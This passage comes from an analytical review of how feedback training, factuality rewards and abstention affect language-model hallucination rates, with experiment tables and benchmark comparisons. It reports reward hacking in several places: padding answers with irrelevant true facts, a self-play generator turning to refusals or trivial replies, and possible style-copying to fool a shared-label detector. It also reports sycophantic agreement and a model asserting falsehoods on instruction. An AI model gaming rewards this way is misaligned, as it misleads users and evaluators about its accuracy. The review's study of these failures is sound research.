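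Retrieval makes checking easier by giving the rater a document to compare with the answer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses a preference rule based on this comparison. If the supplied documents aren't enough to answer the question, abstaining always beats answering. Otherwise, an attempted answer beats an abstention, and support in the documents takes priority over correctness and completeness. Applied to 100 legal questions with six sets of retrieved documents each, the rule produced 1,220 usable preferences from 3,600 comparisons, and the rest were ties. The rule removes the raters' preference for confident guesses if the documents are accurate and someone correctly judges whether they are enough to answer the question.

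Running a program is another way to check it, but incomplete tests can miss errors, just as partial observation can. Wen and colleagues' programming reward used only the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate what people do, while the full sets averaged 34 tests. For actions with delayed effects, *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences before asking for feedback, which requires a simulator that is accurate about the relevant facts.

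Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't guarantee an improvement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model using AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models whose judges had instructions that played down those values. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to cause this, so the result shows that the problem can occur but doesn't show that it is typical.

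In debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge. The method relies on the opponent of a false answer being able to point out a flaw that the judge can verify. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of debate, AI-written critiques and generated tests had not evaluated them on subtle, misleading errors. Such an evaluation matters because, in the checking model, a debate can raise c by directing the judge to the decisive fact, but it can also raise u by making the false answer more persuasive. If u rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the judge has to check more than 47% of comparisons, instead of 37.5%, for a guess that is never right to lose more often than it wins. Checking more than half is enough at any u, as long as each check catches the error.

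## Factual errors measured in feedback-trained models

If facts follow no pattern, feedback on one set of questions should teach a model almost none of the facts needed to answer another set. It could still teach the model to leave out claims it is likely to get wrong. Controlled experiments can test this by training the same model in several ways and comparing the results. Comparisons of commercial models can't isolate the effect of feedback, but they measure the reliability of systems that people use.

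### Automatic fact-checks as feedback

Professional fact-checkers take about nine minutes to check one biography, so most experiments on factual accuracy use automatic checks. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used FactScore, which splits an answer into single claims and checks each against Wikipedia. They collected ten model-written biographies of each of 296 well-known people. They then compared pairs of biographies of the same person, counted the one with the larger share of supported claims as better, and trained on these comparisons with DPO. Ten biographies form 45 pairs, so there were at most 13,320 pairs.

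They then tested Llama-2-7B on 59 other people. Compared with imitation training alone, DPO reduced false claims per biography from 5.2 to 2.0 and raised correct ones from 12.2 to 17.1. The feedback can't have taught the model the extra correct facts, because none of the training biographies was about these 59 people. The model must have stored those facts already and become more likely to state them.

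In a second version of the experiment, Tian and colleagues used no outside source and scored each claim by how consistently Llama-1-7B, an older model, answered a question about it in 20 attempts. Training on these scores left 2.1 false claims per biography, nearly as few as training on the Wikipedia checks, but the number of correct claims fell slightly to 11.3. Much of the reduction in errors was therefore possible without truth labels.

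*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied a more typical form of post-training, with Llama-2-70B and a wide range of instructions. In its ordinary version of DPO, the model itself judged how well its replies followed instructions. This raised the number of correct claims per biography from 21.1 to 24.6, but it also raised false claims from 26.8 to 35.0 and made the biographies 22% longer. Adding 3,315 pairs ranked by a fact-checker reduced false claims to 30.3 and correct ones to 23.7.

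The best version also changed the imitation stage. For factual prompts, the model imitated its own earlier answers instead of human-written ones, which might contain facts it had never stored. It then made 28.5 false claims and 25.9 correct ones per biography, so more than half of its claims about people were still false. An automatic judge rated its general replies about as highly as those of the ordinary version.

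The increase in errors under ordinary DPO is relevant to the assumption that labels are correct. The judge rewarded helpfulness, which often meant more detail, so its preferences were not labels of factual accuracy.

### True answers from outside the model

In a smaller experiment by Lin and colleagues, training a model to prefer more accurate answers made it less accurate. When Llama-2-7B wrote biographies, 55.4% of its claims were correct if it could consult retrieved documents and 39.1% if it could not. The researchers trained the model to prefer the biographies written with documents to those written without them. After this training, only 23.5% of its claims were correct when it wrote without documents. The share was 41.6% when the training pairs were instead both written without documents and ranked by FactScore.

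This failure is most relevant to coverage. The preferred biographies contained facts that the unaided model could rarely produce, so the comparisons poorly represented the answers it would give after training. But the experiment doesn't establish that poor coverage caused the failure, because Schulman's argument about imitation predicts a similar result and likelihood displacement under DPO could also have contributed.

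Measured error rates can depend as much on the test questions as on the training. Tian and colleagues found that 25% of the claims in biographies by Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model trained with RLHF, were false. Lin and colleagues measured 67% for the much larger Llama-2-70B-Chat. Both used FactScore, but with different prompts and checking models. Tian and colleagues also asked only about well-known people, while Lin and colleagues included obscure ones. The choice of people probably explains much of the gap, though comparing the two studies can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

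### What a factuality reward leaves out

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After an imitation stage, the model wrote four answers to each of about 4,000 prompts, which gave roughly 16,000 scored answers. VeriScore, a relative of FactScore, checked their claims against Google search results. If an answer contained T claims, of which F were supported, its reward was

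$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,b,$$

where b is 1 if a language model judged the answer better than the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the value of detail and of general quality.

The table gives averages over six tests. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred by GPT-4o |
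|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and general quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The model with the best factual scores gave the least useful answers, because it had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, a model asked about Leon Wildes, an immigration lawyer, wrote that it had few details about his work and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. This can happen even when every truth label is right, because the reward doesn't measure relevance. Theorems that count only false statements don't cover this failure.

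Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried a simpler reward. A language model checks the whole answer against retrieved web pages, and the answer earns 1 if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The team trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and several alternatives, so the results compare different kinds of feedback on one model. AlpacaEval, in the last column, is an automatic test of general helpfulness.

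| Training of Qwen3-8B | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Imitation of its most factual answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO on factual comparisons | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, general quality score | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
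| Reinforcement learning, contradiction check | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

A reward for general quality made long answers less accurate, as the ordinary training in FLAME had. Both rewards for factual accuracy reduced errors, so the outcome depended on what the feedback measured. The contradiction check reduced errors with little loss of helpfulness. In biographies, it cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

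### More abstention, little new knowledge

On short questions, the contradiction check worked mainly by teaching the model to abstain. The table gives results on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The other figures are derived from the published error rates and the accuracy on attempted questions.

| Test | Stage | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
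|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA | After | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA | Before | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA | After | 44% | 28% | 28% |

(The abstract of the paper gives the reductions as "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers". These are percentage points. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%.)

When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy rose only from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. This fits the theory of arbitrary facts, since the training added almost no knowledge about the test questions. The results also support the conjecture that abstention can generalise. The training prompts came from ordinary chatbot conversations, yet the model abstained more on test questions of a different kind, and mostly on those it would have got wrong.

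The model still guessed too often on PopQA. With one point for a correct answer and minus one for a wrong answer, it would score about −9 out of 100, so always abstaining would have been better. On GPQA it would score about 16.

The reward is unusual because "I don't know" earns 1, the same as a correct answer. A model that is 99% sure has an expected reward of 0.99 for answering and 1 for abstaining, so the reward amounts to a confidence target of 100%. The KL penalty and early stopping keep the model answering. When Chen, Asai and colleagues used too weak a penalty in one experiment, the model produced very short, uninformative answers. They also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, so the tests that showed no loss of ability had partly determined when training stopped.

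These experiments used far fewer judgements than the worst-case bounds require. An earlier calculation gave about 28 million comparisons for an accurate linear reward model, whereas Tian and colleagues used at most 13,320 pairs for biographies, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used about 16,000 scored answers. The results are consistent with the bound because the experiments had a much easier goal, which was to reduce errors from a high starting level without any guarantee. After the 2025 training runs, about a third of the claims in long answers were still false or unsupported.

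### When the test shares its labels with the training

The largest claimed reduction in a recent experiment depends heavily on who judged the answers. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) used DPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on 21,000 pairs from HaluEval, a dataset that contrasts reference answers with false ones written by ChatGPT. On 4,500 held-out prompts, the measured hallucination rate fell from 85.5% to 37.7%.

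The researchers measured errors with a detector they had trained on HaluEval. They did not use the detector to choose the training pairs, so DPO did not optimise the model directly against it. But the model and the detector learned from the same labels to distinguish reference answers from ChatGPT's false ones. If the two kinds of answer also differ in length or wording, the model can lower its measured error rate by copying the style of the reference answers.

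Two results suggest that this is a serious possibility. When Chundru and Biswas removed the source text that the detector was supposed to check against, the detector's F1 score (which combines missed errors and false alarms) fell only from 0.97 to 0.96 on question answering. They suggest that false answers are often implausible enough to recognise from the question alone, but telltale wording would explain the result equally well. The source text mattered much more for summaries, where the score fell from 0.96 to 0.73.

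The detector also failed on unfamiliar material. On 106 biomedical claims, its accuracy was 34.9% and its F1 score was 0.517, exactly what a detector would get by flagging every claim. It may have flagged many true answers from the untrained Qwen model because they looked unlike the reference answers in HaluEval. In the extreme case, 37.7% of the answers could have been false both before and after training, with the detector wrongly flagging 77% of the true answers before training and none afterwards. This would produce the published figures.

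Chundru and Biswas acknowledge the problem and call their result a "co-evaluation rather than a fully held-out test". Some of the reduction may be real, but to measure how much, people or an independent method would have to check a sample of the model's answers.

Other experiments have the same problem to different degrees.

| Experiment | Training signal | Scorer in the test | More independent evidence |
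|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | FactScore | FactScore | Human checks |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | VeriScore with one set of models | VeriScore with other models | None from people |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Contradiction check by Qwen3-32B | Claim checks by GPT-4.1 models | Answer keys for short questions |
| Chundru and Biswas | HaluEval labels | Detector trained on HaluEval labels | None for the trained model |

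Human checks by Tian and colleagues show how much such a scorer can distort a result. For biographies by Llama-1-7B, FactScore measured accuracy at 66.9% before training and 92.1% after. People, also checking against Wikipedia, found 58.2% and 84.6%. FactScore overestimated accuracy both times, though its measured gain was about right. Its score after training implied that 8% of the claims were still false, compared with 15% in the human check. On medical questions, FactScore showed a gain of 27 percentage points, while people found a gain of only 18.

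Using different models to check claims in training and testing helps only if the models make different mistakes. Two checkers that search the web may both accept a false claim from the same popular page. The 2025 paper *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* separates training from testing somewhat further. It uses a training reward that needs no search, and it notes that this reward is not identical to the final test measure.

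A detector's verdict also becomes less informative once a model trains against it. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, trained a generator to write false claims that a detector would miss, to improve the detector. They point out that the generator can also earn its reward by writing a true claim, which the detector rightly doesn't flag, so they added checks against known answers and source documents. The generator then learned to refuse or give trivial replies, which required a further penalty.

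### Deployed models with and without search

OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, hallucinated more often than the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for o1. But o3 also gave more correct answers than o1, 59% against 47%. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong.

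Later figures from OpenAI were lower. *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reports that 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations and used an AI grader with web access to check the responses. Major errors appeared in 5.8% of responses with browsing and 10.9% without it. The comparable figures for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were 7.3% and 8.8%, so the rate did not fall with every version.

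A single model can also have very different error rates depending on what the developer counts. Only 0.8% of GPT-5.2's individual claims were incorrect, a lower rate than for whole responses because a response with one error usually contains many correct claims. Changes in the tests also make comparisons over time harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that graders and datasets evolve, so scores for its safety tests are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards. OpenAI also corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because of a configuration error.

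Independent tests avoid some of these problems by asking every model the same questions. AA-Omniscience uses 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, to test what models can recall. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs it, reports three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score counts a correct answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and an abstention as 0, scaled to run from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including abstentions.

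On that last measure, Zieminski's *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?* quotes hallucination rates from spring 2026 of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, a rate of 86% means that it answers 34% of all questions wrongly and abstains on most of the rest, not that 86% of its answers are wrong. Zieminski concludes that GPT-5.5 is the worst leading model for citation work, but a recall test is weak evidence about citations that a model can look up.

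In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first by net score, with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. No GPT-6 model was in the top three on any of the three measures. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how two of the leaders divided their answers.

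| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Which model is more useful depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.1 is better if there is no penalty. With a penalty of nine points, which corresponds to a confidence target of 90%, Carbon would score about 18 and Fable 5.1 about −130. These scores assume the answers would stay the same, but either model might abstain more if the prompt stated the higher penalty.

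Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It was not among the top three by net score, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly. In an earlier version of the ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. Even a model that knows very little can achieve such a rate by abstaining on nearly everything it doesn't know.

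Net scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score of 4.8, according to the accompanying paper. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement is larger than the rise from 4.8 to 54. Memorisation of published questions doesn't seem to explain it, since the average score across 86 models on the public questions was within 0.2 points of the average on the private ones.

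### Tracing errors to assumptions

Deployed models differ in their training text, size, tools and instructions as well as in feedback, and a named product may contain more than one model. For example, the Artificial Analysis ranking lists Opus 4.8 as a fallback for Claude Fable 5. Missing knowledge can also look like a failure of feedback. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Claude Opus 5 as more prone to hallucinations than Fable 5, but Opus 5 also had lower accuracy on AA-Omniscience (61% against 65%), so there were more questions on which it could go wrong.

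The results for o3 are consistent with training on right-or-wrong rewards, which give no credit for abstaining. A mismatch between the training questions and the test could also be a cause. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared two reasoning models with similar models that had no reasoning training. In long factual answers, the reasoning models had a smaller share of supported claims: 44.7% for DeepSeek-R1 against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and 38.3% for QwQ-32B against 51.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code does not target factual accuracy. QwQ also made more correct claims than its counterpart, much as o3 did, but R1 made fewer, so a tendency to make more claims can't explain the lower share in both models.

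*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) addresses the problem by rewarding each reasoning step that the evidence supports, as well as the final answer. This changes both what the labels measure and which questions the training covers, so an improvement would not show which of the two had caused the problem.

A more recent case resembles o3 on a smaller scale. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. The most direct reading is that its threshold for answering dropped. A change in how training rewarded abstention could have caused this, but so could equally other training that made the model more willing to answer in general.

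The gap between GPT-5.2's results with and without browsing has a clearer cause, because only the model's access to search differs. The comparison doesn't show whether the remaining 5.8% came from bad sources, misread pages or questions the model should have declined to answer.

Some false statements don't come from missing facts. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent Claude models to follow a developer's instructions to assert something false when the likely harm is low. Better coverage of facts or a reward for abstaining when uncertain would not fix this. The behaviour is consistent with feedback that rewards obedience to instructions over truth, which again concerns what the labels measure, but Anthropic's finding doesn't establish that feedback caused it.
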